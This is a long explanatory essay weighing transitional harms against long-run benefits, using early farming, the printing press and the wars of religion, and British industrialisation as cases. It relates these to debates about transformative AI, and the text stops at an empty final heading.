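# Should a hard transition count against a technology that turns out well?

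## What it means for a hard transition to count against a technology

Transitional instability is severe disruption, such as war, lost livelihoods or the collapse of institutions, that accompanies the spread of a technology and later ends. The technology may still do a great deal of good. Farming feeds nearly everyone alive, yet the skeletons of early farmers suggest that many of them had worse health than the foragers before them. Anyone deciding about a new technology that may follow the same pattern needs a way to weigh the early harm against the later benefit. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, and they give different answers. The question has become practical again because many people expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

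One camp treats disruption as a temporary harm worth accepting for the benefits. Quartz (2026) gives the usual example of American farming, which employed about 41% of workers in 1900, 16% in 1945 and 2% in 2000, while the economy reorganised without collapsing. Ma (2025), in *AI will spark ‘violent task churn’ in the economy*, reports that JPMorgan similarly expects AI to bring turmoil in some industries and a rise in productivity in less than seven years. McKinsey's *Five lessons from history on AI, automation, and employment* calls the historical record on jobs "quite reassuring", even if some workers suffer badly. The economist Tyler Cowen goes further in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He grants that the printing press helped to bring on the Wars of Religion but thinks that anyone replaying history would "take the printing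 press in a heartbeat". He expects AI to do a large absolute amount of harm too, but thinks the good will outweigh it.

A 2026 forum essay, *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, draws the opposite conclusion from nearly the same facts. Its author accepts that farming and industry brought long-run benefits, but argues that both harmed most of the people they immediately affected, who had no reason to care about those benefits. The author then forecasts from a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar cases. If the largest technological changes usually brought a bad period first, AI probably will too. The author offers a conditional bet at two-to-one odds that if superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) has led to at least a moderately good future by 2040, people will widely agree that there was a period when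 AI was clearly doing net harm.

The author acknowledges that vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control do not fit the pattern, since they helped at once and went on helping. He or she suggests that some technologies do good directly, while others work by changing production and coordination, and so tend to strengthen whoever already holds power. Farming first brought more food, and industry brought jobs and cheap goods, but both caused harm later through indirect effects. If so, AI's mild effect on employment so far would tell us little about the harm it might do later.

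This is weak evidence for a base rate. Farming and industry inspired the thesis, so they cannot also test it. To widen the sample, the author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, which added writing, iron, and a bundle of electricity, computing and telecommunications. The author then asked whether one could plausibly argue that each was net negative for most people at first, after an earlier, neutral wording had produced a list with no harms. The author discloses all this, admits to having written the conclusion before looking for the evidence, and adds that with so few and such different cases, views about what has changed could easily outweigh the base rate. One reader objected that electricity and telecommunications had spread fairly smoothly, and the author half agreed about electricity. The remaining support for the thesis is mostly the explanation about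 power and indirect effects, plus one very old case on which there is a good deal of independent evidence.

### What farming did to the first farmers

Children who are often ill or underfed grow less, so adult bones keep a rough record of childhood health. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) reports measurements of 407 skeletons from central and southeastern Europe, dating from about 7100 BC to AD 850. Men averaged 171 cm among the foragers and 163 cm among the first farmers; women averaged 157 cm and 152 cm. It took some six thousand years, until the early medieval period, for women to be about as tall as the forager women had been, and men were still shorter than the forager men. However, these foragers were unusually large people who lived in semi-permanent settlements on the Danube with plenty of fish,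 so the drop probably overstates how much height a typical forager population lost by taking up farming.

Migration complicates the picture further, because many of Europe's first farmers came from elsewhere and may have been genetically shorter. To account for this, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, studied 167 prehistoric Europeans for whom they had both bones and DNA. They compared each person's height, estimated from the bones, with the height predicted from genetic variants. Relative to earlier foragers, early farmers were on average 3.82 cm shorter than predicted. With a fuller adjustment for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and was no longer statistically significant. Only 23 of the 167 people had lived before farming. The result suggests that early farmers were harmed, but doesn't prove it.

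Separate evidence from disease suggests that some of farming's harms came late. People in the Fertile Crescent began to farm roughly 12,000 years ago. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched the remains of 1,313 ancient people for microbial DNA. They detected infections of animal origin only from about 6,500 years ago, with a peak around 5,000 years ago, when livestock had become widespread. Anyone who judged farming by its first few thousand years might have missed one of its larger harms, which is the forum author's point about indirect effects.

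Early farmers probably had more illness than foragers but lived about as long, so the forum author overreaches in claiming that farming greatly worsened lifespans as well as health. The burial evidence collected in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* puts average life expectancy at 21.6 years for hunter-gatherers, 21.2 for small-scale gardeners and 24.9 for farmers, with no statistically significant difference among them. Births changed more than deaths at first. Estimates for the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, show a rise from 4.5 children per woman to 10. In the standard theory, which *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* sets out, populations grew fast until mortality, especially among infants, caught up. These changes varied by place. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population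 dynamics* cites a growing body of work in which foragers and farmers in many regions differed less in body size, diet and disease than the classic account holds.

### Compared with what

The transition cost of a technology is the total harm that transitional instability does, compared with what would have happened without the technology or with a slower spread. Foraging also did heavy harm. *When parental care hurts* reports that fewer than half of children reach adulthood among present-day foragers. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who mix foraging with some cultivation, *Demography of grandmothering* puts deaths before the first birthday at 19% and deaths between one and five at 13.9%. Illness and death among early farmers therefore count against farming only to the extent that they exceeded levels like these. There probably was an excess, since moves from foraging to farming seem on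 average to raise child mortality, but it is much smaller than the total number of child deaths among early farmers.

Readers of the forum essay made the same point about industry. One wrote that since Roman times more people had died in large cities than were born there, and that children had worked long before there were factories. The author answered that places which industrialised early suffered enormous harm from pollution. That would be the right kind of answer if those places did worse than similar places without factories.

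Cowen uses the comparison against anyone who would rather wait. He argues that the calm most living Americans have known, with American power unchallenged and no radical technological change, is ending anyway, so no "ongoing stasis" option exists. He may well be right about that, but some alternatives could still be less turbulent than others, including a slower arrival of the same technology. Marginal Revolution's post argues against slowing down, claiming that international cooperation is not an option and that delay would hand the lead to China. Whether a slower path is realistic therefore depends partly on who is choosing, since a single company that pauses may change very little, while an agreement among all the leading developers might change a lot.

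Delaying a technology also does harm, because people go without its benefits for longer and deaths it would have prevented still occur. For a vaccine, this harm can be most of what has to be weighed.

### Cost, complaint and permanent loss

Two people could agree on every figure for the harm a transition caused and still disagree about what those figures imply, because instability can count against a technology in three ways.

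One way to count a hard transition against a technology is to include its harms in a single total of everyone's losses and gains. If later welfare matters as much as earlier welfare, a benefit that lasts for many generations will outweigh almost any temporary disruption. On this view, a bad century is regrettable but worth accepting, and Cowen's answer about the printing press is a natural one.

A hard transition can also count against a technology as a complaint by the people who bear it. A worker ruined by a machine can ask why strangers' gains should make his ruin acceptable, and the size of those gains does not obviously answer the question. In the American farm example, Quartz describes displaced workers "and their descendants" moving into new kinds of work. A granddaughter's office job can make up for her grandfather's lost farm in a running total, but it does nothing for him. Compensation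 might have answered his complaint, but later generations cannot pay earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* records the thought that, without such direct reciprocity, considerations of justice may not apply between generations at all. One could equally conclude that the complaint goes unanswered. The strength of the complaint depends a lot on how long the hardship lasts. Someone who loses five years' income and then recovers it twice over has much less to complain of than someone who dies before things improve, even if the totals match.

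Finally, instability can cause permanent loss. A war can burn libraries that cannot be replaced, and a dictator who takes power in the confusion may found a regime that nobody can remove. The most extreme case is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Here, the amount people suffer during the transition matters less than the chance that the transition destroys the benefit that was supposed to justify it. The forum essay does not distinguish these two concerns, and lists unemployment and riots alongside engineered plagues and nuclear war.

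This last danger is easy to miss in hindsight. Saying that a technology "turned out well" implies that the worst did not happen, but someone deciding in advance cannot know that it won't. History is also a poor guide to the odds, because people can only study transitions that humanity survived.

These judgments can differ. A disruption that ruins a few thousand people in a country of millions may be a small loss for the country as a whole and still leave each of them with a strong complaint. An arms race in which nobody has yet lost anything may leave no one with a complaint, but carry a risk of permanent loss that outweighs everything else.

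### Whether, how fast, and in what order

Cowen's question about the printing press offers two choices, to take it or leave it. Most real decisions involve other choices. A government may be deciding how fast to let a technology spread, or in what order developments should come. Someone could think that a rough transition is almost no reason to reject AI altogether but a strong reason not to have it this decade.

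Whether to have a technology should depend on the harms it would cause at any speed and under any arrangement. Speed matters when people or institutions could adapt if they had more time. McKinsey is reassuring about employment but warns that workers could lose their jobs faster than before if firms adopt automation rapidly, and that a larger share of the workforce could be exposed if many sectors automate at once. When an occupation declines slowly, older workers can retire and younger ones can train for something else, but a fast decline gives neither group enough time.

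Order matters when one change makes another safe. A town that builds sewers before its population doubles fares better than one that builds them afterwards, even if both grow at the same speed. The forum author describes a lucky case in which a well-behaved superintelligence sets up a universal basic income before it eliminates jobs, and counts it among the ways the gloomy prediction could fail. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) argues more generally that AI's effects will depend on law and policy as well as on what the systems can do, and that the open question is how the process unfolds and who wins and loses by it. Staging means setting the speed and order in which people develop or release a technology, so that safeguards and institutions can keep up. Each delay is justified only if its benefits outweigh what is lost by waiting.

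### Discounting, persons and irreversibility

Discounting gives a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. A social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a public decision-maker reduces that weight. Part of the rate may reflect that later people are expected to be richer and to need the extra benefit less. Another part, pure time preference, gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. Suppose a town can either repair its roads this summer or plant trees that will shelter its houses in forty years. The higher the town's discount rate, the stronger the case for repairing the roads. In a hard transition the harm comes early and the benefit late, so a higher rate tends to count against the technology. The forum author mentions this only in a footnote, which objects that the philosopher Toby Ord's work on advancing progress assumes no time preference.

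On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts whether or not they would exist anyway. A couple who put off having a child for a year will have a different child. If the later child has an easier life, the delay can count as an improvement on the impersonal view, but it is hard to name anyone it made better off. The non-identity problem is that a choice that changes who is born seems to harm none of the people born because of it. Farming raises this problem on a vast scale. It led to so many more births that most people in an early farming village would never have existed if their ancestors had kept foraging, so it is awkward to say that farming harmed them, however poor their health.

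A choice or harm is irreversible if nobody can later undo it without giving up too much. The owner of an old oak can leave it standing this year and fell it next year, but cannot fell it this year and restore it next year. Leaving it standing therefore has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A choice can be irreversible even when the disruption it causes passes, and farming seems to have gradually become irreversible. *Spread of the cycles* describes early cultivation as something people did alongside foraging and sometimes gave up. But farmed land supported more people, and once there were too many to feed by foraging in the surrounding country, they could no longer go back.

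## The printing press and the wars of religion

Johannes Gutenberg built the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds and printers had set up presses in about 205 cities. Large-scale religious war came much later. Martin Luther began his attack on Catholic practice in 1517, the French wars of religion ran from 1562 to 1598, and the Thirty Years' War devastated Germany from 1618 to 1648. An observer in 1500 could reasonably have thought printing was a harmless way to make books cheaper.

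As with farming, much of the harm came late and indirectly. It is far better documented than anything that happened to early farmers, but the long gap left time for other causes to intervene, so it is hard to say how much of the harm to attribute to the transition to printing.

### From cheap books to rival churches

The proposed causal chain starts with a large increase in the number of books. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, puts the total printed by 1500 at nearly eight million, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. But Fourie, in *What is an Incunabulum?*, gives about 20 million volumes for the first fifty years and almost 200 million for the next century.

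The Church was using cheap print before Luther used it to spread dissent. It was one of the printers' best early customers, and ordered indulgences (certificates that remitted punishment for sins), papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Rubin recounts that Luther's 30 publications sold over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. A typical Protestant pamphlet had about eight pages, so it was cheap and easy to hide. Authors wrote these pamphlets to be read aloud to people who could not read. Printed sheets were expensive to transport, so printers in other towns usually made their own editions. Local preachers repeated the arguments from the pulpit.

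The Church then lost its monopoly. Luther's complaints were not new. Becker, Pfaff and Rubin (2016), in *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation*, describe several earlier movements that attacked the wealth and corruption of the clergy, including the Waldensians, the Lollards and the followers of the Prague preacher Jan Hus, whom the Church had burned at the stake in 1415. The Church and its allies suppressed all of them. People had wanted reform for centuries, so something else must explain why Luther's attempt succeeded. Printing is an obvious candidate, because burning an author might not stop a text that printers in a dozen towns had already copied.

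Political fragmentation is another possible explanation. The Church relied on rulers to punish heretics, and the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Central Europe, was divided into principalities and self-governing cities under an elected emperor. Many of its rulers had reasons not to punish heretics. Frederick the Wise of Saxony seems to have stayed a pious Catholic and owned a huge collection of relics, yet he protected Luther, partly to keep the pope out of his affairs.

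Princes who broke with Rome could seize Church property and gain control of the clergy, but they seldom allowed free religious choice. As Becker and colleagues explain, they usually set up territorial churches with themselves at the head, replacing one monopoly with many small ones. Religious disagreements thus became disputes between states with armies. In 1546 the emperor Charles V invaded Protestant Germany with the pope's backing and won on the battlefield, but by 1552 a rebellion of German princes, some of them his former allies, had driven him into Italy.

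Printing clearly matters to the early part of this story. By the end, rulers were making the decisions, and they might have fought over land and authority even if no pamphlets had been printed.

### What early presses changed

Printers preferred large cities with many readers, and such cities might have grown faster or turned Protestant anyway. Dittmar and Rubin both try to address this problem by using distance from Mainz as what economists call an instrumental variable. Gutenberg's associates kept the method of casting metal type secret and spread outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get a press earlier for reasons unconnected with their prospects. If those cities then changed in ways that distant ones did not, the presses are a likely explanation, but only if distance from Mainz affected the outcome solely through printing.

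Dittmar studied city populations because few income records exist. Cities that had a press by 1500 had grown no faster than similar cities in the previous century. Over the next hundred years, they grew by about 20 percentage points more in a direct comparison, and by 78 points more in an estimate based on distance from Mainz. These figures imply that printing accounted for 18% to 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century. The higher estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error half its size. As a check, Dittmar repeated the analysis with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result.

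Ports benefited most, which fits Dittmar's explanation that printed textbooks on arithmetic and bookkeeping made people better at trade. However, city growth is a rough guide to welfare. More people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants, and other places may have lost some of what the cities gained. Dittmar's percentages rest on the assumption that presses in one city did not slow growth in another.

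Rubin asks whether the same early presses made cities more likely to become Protestant. Using distance from Mainz as an instrument for having a press, he finds that a press by 1500 raised the probability by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 points in 1560 and 28.7 points in 1600. Without the instrument, the estimates are 9.4 points in 1560 and 11.0 in 1600, with no clear effect in 1530. Rubin explains the difference by arguing that cities with bishops and universities attracted printers but resisted reform, which would hide the effect of the press in a simple comparison. That is plausible, but the large estimates then depend heavily on the instrument. In one alternative model the 1600 estimate is negative, though not statistically significant. Rubin's published version of *Printing and Protestants* (2014) gives an effect of at least 29 points by 1600. It seems fairly safe to conclude that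 presses helped Protestantism spread in its first decades, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

Becoming Protestant is not a harm, and Rubin does not test whether printing led to war. Witch-hunting offers a more direct link between books and killing. European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. The best-known handbook, *Malleus maleficarum*, first appeared in 1487. It urged secular judges to hunt witches, gave them instructions for interrogating suspects, and defended torture. Printers had issued 28 editions by 1650.

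Across 553 Central European cities, the odds of a city holding its first witch trial were about 30% higher when printers had issued nearly three editions of the book in the previous ten years rather than about one. Yet cities close to where the book was printed were no more likely to hold trials than distant ones. The number of recent editions in any given year was also the same for every city, so the 30% difference could also reflect other things that changed in those decades. Trials in nearby towns seem to have mattered too, which suggests that officials learned from their neighbours as well as from print. The press probably helped to spread witch-hunting, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the 30% figure alone.

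### How many died, and how much was due to print

Historians usually put deaths in the French wars of religion at between two and four million, and deaths in the Thirty Years' War at between about 4.5 and eight million. Hunger and disease killed far more people than battle did. Older accounts estimated that Germany lost a third or more of its population between 1618 and 1648, while many recent estimates are closer to 15% or 20%. More exact figures are hard to produce because records are patchy, and a village whose people fled can look much like one whose people died. Losses also varied greatly by region. Dittmar cites population losses of up to 30% in parts of northeastern Germany, where most people were Protestant.

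The wars also destroyed some of the benefits of printing. The output of German presses fell by roughly 80% during the Thirty Years' War. Between 1500 and 1800, German cities with early presses grew more slowly than those without them, and Dittmar connects this with the fighting. Printed propaganda had helped create the religious divisions behind the fighting, so he does not treat the wars as bad luck that happened to hit printing cities.

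That is a fair reason to blame printing for some of the deaths, but every one of these wars also had other causes. Christians had fought large religious wars before Gutenberg. Crusaders devastated southern France in the early thirteenth century to stamp out the Cathar heresy, and after Hus's execution his followers fought a succession of Catholic armies in Bohemia. In France, the death of King Henry II in 1559 left the crown to his young sons, and great noble families competed to control them. Dutch Catholics as well as Protestants resented the new taxes their Spanish ruler tried to impose. The Thirty Years' War is hard to explain as a quarrel about doctrine, because Catholic France paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Catholic Habsburgs and then entered the war on Sweden's side.

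Timing also weakens the case against print. The deadliest of the wars began in 1618, but in Rubin's results the effect of an early press fell by almost half between 1530 and 1600. He suggests that politics mattered more as the sixteenth century went on, and that printing had reached many more cities by 1600.

Estimating printing's share of the deaths requires guessing what would have happened without it. If a war that killed six million people had a 75% chance of happening with printing and a 50% chance without it, printing would have added 1.5 million expected deaths. If the chance without printing was 70%, it would have added 300,000. Rubin's comparison of cities cannot show which estimate is closer, because pamphlets printed in one city could convert people in another, and a war between princes affects cities whether or not they have a press.

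Blame is also harder to divide if the causes depended on each other. Perhaps the Thirty Years' War required both a divided Church and ambitious princes. Removing either would then have prevented the war, so a historian could blame each for all the deaths. For someone deciding about a technology, the useful question is what would change if the technology were different and the princes were the same.

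Historians have argued over the same problem in broader terms. Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) is the classic argument that print was a cause in its own right. Eisenstein held that printing changed how people thought and whom they felt loyal to, because silent readers could join distant causes with no supporters in their own parish. Rubin largely agrees, but also presents the opposing views. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin thought the press immensely important, but still called it "ridiculous" to describe the Reformation as its child. Adrian Johns argued that handwritten books and the habits around them lasted for more than a century after Gutenberg. Rubin answers that the speed of copying is what mattered for the Reformation, and that handwritten books could survive alongside print.

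Robert Scribner's objection is harder to answer. Becker and colleagues report that he denied the Reformation had mass support and emphasized leaders and militants instead. Printers could supply a preacher with arguments, but someone still had to persuade the town council. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, add that ideas about the role of books are based largely on Germany in Luther's first years, when Protestants dominated the presses, and they doubt that other countries followed the same pattern. This matters for the death toll because millions of the deaths were in France.

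Eisenstein's view is convincing for the 1520s, when print gave Luther an audience that Hus never had. It explains much less convincingly why armies were still fighting in Germany in the 1640s.

### Hammond's comparison with AI

The economist Samuel Hammond uses this history to warn about AI in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. He accepts that the immediate causes of the English Civil War were complicated, but thinks the larger story was technological disruption. Printing took off in England in the decades before the war. Cheap print showed people that their neighbours disagreed with them, and helped religious radicals find each other and organise against the established Church. When Parliament's control over the press collapsed in 1643, the radicals could publish and sell their work freely. Within a few years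 the conflict had led to mass violence and the execution of the king.

In Hammond's account, the modern state also came out of this period. Rulers built armies and professional tax offices, forcing the neighbours they threatened to do the same, until the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 and states recognised each other's borders. Individual rights and the rule of law depended on these stronger governments. According to the Foundation for American Innovation essay, printing made such institutions possible, "but only after a bloody dialectic".

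Hammond starts by assuming that widespread access to powerful AI will be at least as destabilising as the press. He reasons that institutions depend on how hard it is to find information, monitor people and coordinate them. If AI changes this quickly and governments adapt slowly, power will move to whoever adapts faster. He points to New York, where ride-hailing apps cut the taxis' share of trips from about 90% to 10% in five years and left private platforms doing much of what the city's regulator used to do. The Foundation for American Innovation essay sketches a possible future up to the 2040s in which American government recedes in much the same way, until private cities and companies provide most public services. It ends with the point that the order of risks matters, because if early AI wrecks institutions without killing anyone, people may lack those institutions when more dangerous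 AI arrives.

Hammond expects AI to bring large benefits. He does not argue for pausing it, and would rather see governments adopt it themselves and developers speed up its defensive uses.

The English example is weaker than he makes it. Fighting began in 1642, so by his own dating the controls on printing collapsed after the war had started. Pamphlets inflamed the conflict, but the breakdown of royal authority also helps to explain why there were so many of them. The king had already provoked a rebellion in Scotland by imposing a new prayer book there, and had quarrelled with his English subjects for years over taxes. If printing made existing conflicts worse, that suggests AI's effects will depend a great deal on which conflicts already exist when it arrives. This is still a reason for concern, but it does not justify assuming by default that AI will be "at least as destabilising".

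On Hammond's account of the state, the wars may have helped produce one of the benefits. If rulers built capable governments mainly because they feared invasion, a more peaceful Europe might have had weaker ones. Even so, much of the credit might belong to gunpowder. Dittmar notes that the historian Fernand Braudel ranked artillery and ocean navigation alongside printing as the great technological revolutions of the period.

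### Could Europe have had the books without the wars?

The gains from literacy and trade do not seem to have required a war. In Dittmar's figures for the sixteenth century, Spanish cities with early presses outgrew other Spanish cities by about 51 percentage points, and the gaps in Portugal and Poland were similar. None of these countries had a war between Catholics and Protestants at home during that century. In Germany, the advantage was only 4 points. In the Netherlands, where Dutch rebels fought Spain for decades, printing cities grew more slowly than the rest. The comparison is rough, because Poland had only three early printing cities and Portugal four. Italy also does not fit the pattern. It had more printing cities than anywhere else and avoided religious war, yet those cities grew hardly any faster than others.

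Countries kept the peace in very different ways. Spain relied on censorship and the Inquisition, so persecution offset some of the benefit of fewer war deaths. Poland is a more encouraging case. In 1573 its nobles, who belonged to several churches, promised not to shed blood over religion, and the country had both Protestants and presses without a civil war between the faiths. In Germany, the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, and it prevented a general war for about sixty years while the presses kept running. But it left out Calvinists and never fully settled who owned former Church lands, and both problems contributed to the war that began in 1618.

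These examples suggest that printing could have spread without the wars. Better settlements could have prevented much of the killing, and contemporaries knew how to write them. It is less clear that anyone could have prevented it by slowing the spread of printing. Printing was a new trade outside the guild rules, and Dittmar finds that neither princes nor the Church regulated it in its first fifty years. Rubin thinks the Church would have struggled to suppress it even if it had wanted to. A ruler who banned presses would mainly have driven printers to the next town. The worst consequences were also a century away, so nobody in 1460 could have said what a delay was meant to achieve.

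### The late start of Ottoman printing

The Ottoman Empire comes closest to showing what a long delay in printing would have done. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, and Armenian and Greek printers followed, but Muslims there did not print books in Arabic script until the eighteenth century. In 1727 the sultan permitted İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, to print non-religious works, and Müteferrika published his first book, a dictionary, in 1729. He had printed only seventeen titles by the early 1740s, and printing in Arabic script did not become common until the nineteenth century.

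The Ottomans avoided a war of pamphlets and a split like the one between Catholics and Protestants, but they still had religious conflict. From the early sixteenth century, the Sunni sultans fought repeated wars with the Shia shahs of Safavid Iran and persecuted subjects they suspected of sympathy with the enemy. Each state enforced its own version of Islam with almost no printed propaganda. Large rebellions also broke out in Anatolia around 1600. In seventeenth-century Istanbul, puritan preachers turned crowds against the Sufi orders without a press. Sunni Islam also had no pope, so earlier printing probably would not have produced anything like Luther's revolt.

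The Ottomans influenced events in Europe, which complicates the comparison. Ottoman armies threatened Vienna in the 1520s, and Rubin notes research suggesting that this pressure led the pope and Charles V to make concessions to the reformers. The Ottoman Empire, which had no Arabic-script presses, may therefore have helped the Reformation survive.

The losses are harder to describe, because they consist of books that nobody printed and people who never learned to read. Estimates of Ottoman literacy around 1800 are often only a few per cent, far below the levels in northwestern Europe. The slow spread of printing cannot explain all of that difference, because most Ottoman subjects were villagers with little schooling, and more books would not have given them teachers. Dittmar's estimates do not help measure the losses, since they depend on merchants and ports that could use printed manuals.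 The losses from the delay were probably large by the eighteenth century, when science and administration elsewhere relied on print, but no one has measured them as economists have measured the losses from delays in introducing new crop varieties.

Historians also disagree about whether the delay was a choice. The traditional story is that sultans banned printing in the 1480s and again in 1515, on pain of death. It rests on later reports by Europeans, and no one has found the original decrees. In 1588 Sultan Murad III protected merchants who imported Arabic-script books from Europe, which is hard to reconcile with a strict ban. Some economists argue that sultans depended on religious scholars to make their rule legitimate, and that the scholars would have lost influence if anyone could buy a printed text. Others point to weak demand, since scribes served a small reading public that valued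 good handwriting, and to the expense of casting type for the joined letters of Arabic script. Müteferrika left a good deal of unsold stock when he died, which gives some support to the view that demand was weak.

If the Ottomans adopted printing late mainly because few people wanted printed books, their case is almost no evidence about whether holding back a technology is wise. If sultans or scholars did hold printing back, they deprived the empire of cheap books for more than two centuries without preventing religious wars.

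## Displaced workers, from hand-loom weavers to telephone operators

The link between a machine and a lost job is much more direct than the link between printing and a war, which a historian has to trace across a century and through the decisions of several kings. The records are also better, because employers wrote down wages and census-takers asked about occupations. Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-known case, and economists began arguing about it while it was still going on.

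### Engels' pause

In an 1845 book, Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, concludes that Engels was largely right about the decades before he wrote. On Allen's figures, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Wages had made up most of the lost ground by 1900, but the people who had been working in 1780 had died by then.

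Few of these numbers come directly from records. Economic historians had estimates of national output for only five years between 1760 and 1860, and Allen interpolated the rest. He calculated profit by subtracting total wages and land rent from national income, so any error in wages or output also affects the profit figure. He estimated that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%.

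Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. The new machines made labour more productive only if there were also mills, canals and houses for incoming workers, and employers could not easily substitute extra workers for buildings. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.2 in 1810, so if labour became 10% cheaper relative to capital, employers would raise the ratio of labour to capital by only about 2%. Owners of capital could therefore charge more for it, and the rate of profit rose from around 10% to over 20%.

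Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so the money for new capital had to come from property owners. Allen estimates that they saved about 20% of profits and 14% of rents:

investment = 0.196 × profits + 0.138 × rents

Investment grew with profits, from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the century Britain had enough capital to match the new methods, and wages began to rise with output. Allen fitted his model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it also reproduces when the division shifted between those dates, which is some evidence for his explanation. If he is right, the high profits that Engels resented also funded the investment that later raised wages.

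### Whether labour's share fell

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeats the comparison using newer estimates of output and prices. He also corrects the two famous percentages. Output per worker between 1780 and 1840 rose by 39%, not 46%, by Allen's method. The 12% rise in wages comes from another historian's cost-of-living index, and Allen's own index gives 18%.

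Crafts's main disagreement is about labour's share, and it depends on which prices one uses. Dividing workers' pay by the price of the things they bought shows what they could afford, but calculating their share of national income requires dividing it by the price of everything the country produced. These prices moved differently, partly because cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper. Between 1800 and 1840, pay measured against the price of British output rose by 34%, while output per worker rose by 26%, so labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% to 59.2%.

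The share going to profits did rise, from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but the share going to landowners fell by almost as much. Crafts describes this as redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche". Other estimates mostly support him, including Allen's later work on incomes by social class, which puts labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Allen's 2009 article probably exaggerated the shift of income from workers to capitalists.

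This is a weaker answer to the workers' complaint than it may seem. On Crafts's figures, what an average worker could buy rose by only about 2% between 1790 and 1820, so someone whose working life fell in those years gained almost nothing, whoever was getting the profits. The economic historian Gregory Clark is more optimistic, estimating that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, although Allen replies that even Clark's series contains a pause.

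### A fast-growing population

Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, blame population growth for most of the delay. By the end of the Napoleonic Wars, England's population was growing by 1.5% a year. People were marrying younger, and fewer were dying of typhus and smallpox, partly because of vaccination. Without these changes, real wages in their model grow by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840, compared with an actual 0.15%. Over sixty years, the faster rate would have nearly doubled wages instead of raising them by less than a tenth.

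Crafts and Mills also estimate how fast the population could grow without pushing wages down. The limit was about 0.4% a year before 1760 and 1.5% afterwards, when technology was improving faster. If it had stayed at 0.4%, the same population growth would have cut wages to 12% of their 1780 level by 1840. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because births and deaths would have changed drastically long before wages fell that far. Their model also leaves out any effect of population on invention. Even so, the average worker might well have become poorer without industry, in which case the transition did less harm than the stagnant wages suggest.

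Similarly, the pause disappears in Allen's model when the population doesn't grow. But he points out that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising with output. The two explanations fit together fairly well, since a growing workforce needed more capital when capital was already scarce. Under either explanation, machines did not hold down the average wage by themselves.

### Deaths in the towns

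Wage figures leave out how dangerous it was to live in the new industrial towns. William Farr, who analysed England's death records for the government, calculated from the 1841 figures that a newborn could expect to live about 45 years in Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. Allen links the poor state of the towns to the shortage of capital, which led builders to put up housing as cheaply as they could.

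Towns had been deadlier than the countryside for centuries, so the Industrial Revolution is responsible only for making them deadlier still and for drawing more people into them. It probably did both. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argue that life expectancy in the big provincial cities fell in the 1830s. Adults who moved to Liverpool for the pay could weigh the danger, but many of the dead were infants, who could not.

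### The hand-loom weavers

Hand-loom weavers fared far worse than the average worker, although mechanisation had at first made them better off. Spinning machines produced huge quantities of cheap yarn, which manufacturers needed weavers to turn into cloth. Crafts cites figures that put weavers' pay at 75 pence a week in 1770 and 276 pence in 1805, when a pound was 240 pence. The number of weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. By 1830 their pay had fallen back to 75 pence, although prices were higher than in 1770, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left.

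Crafts attributes the collapse to the power loom, which certainly ended the trade, but much of the fall in pay came before power looms were common. Britain had only about 2,400 in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn, and the high wages had attracted more people than the trade could support. A boy who took up the loom at fifteen in 1805 would have seen the usual pay fall by nearly three-quarters by age forty.

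Other kinds of work grew over the same period. The number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, which Crafts takes as a sign that the economy was creating many new tasks. Few of the new jobs would have suited a forty-year-old weaver with no savings and little schooling.

### What the Luddites asked for

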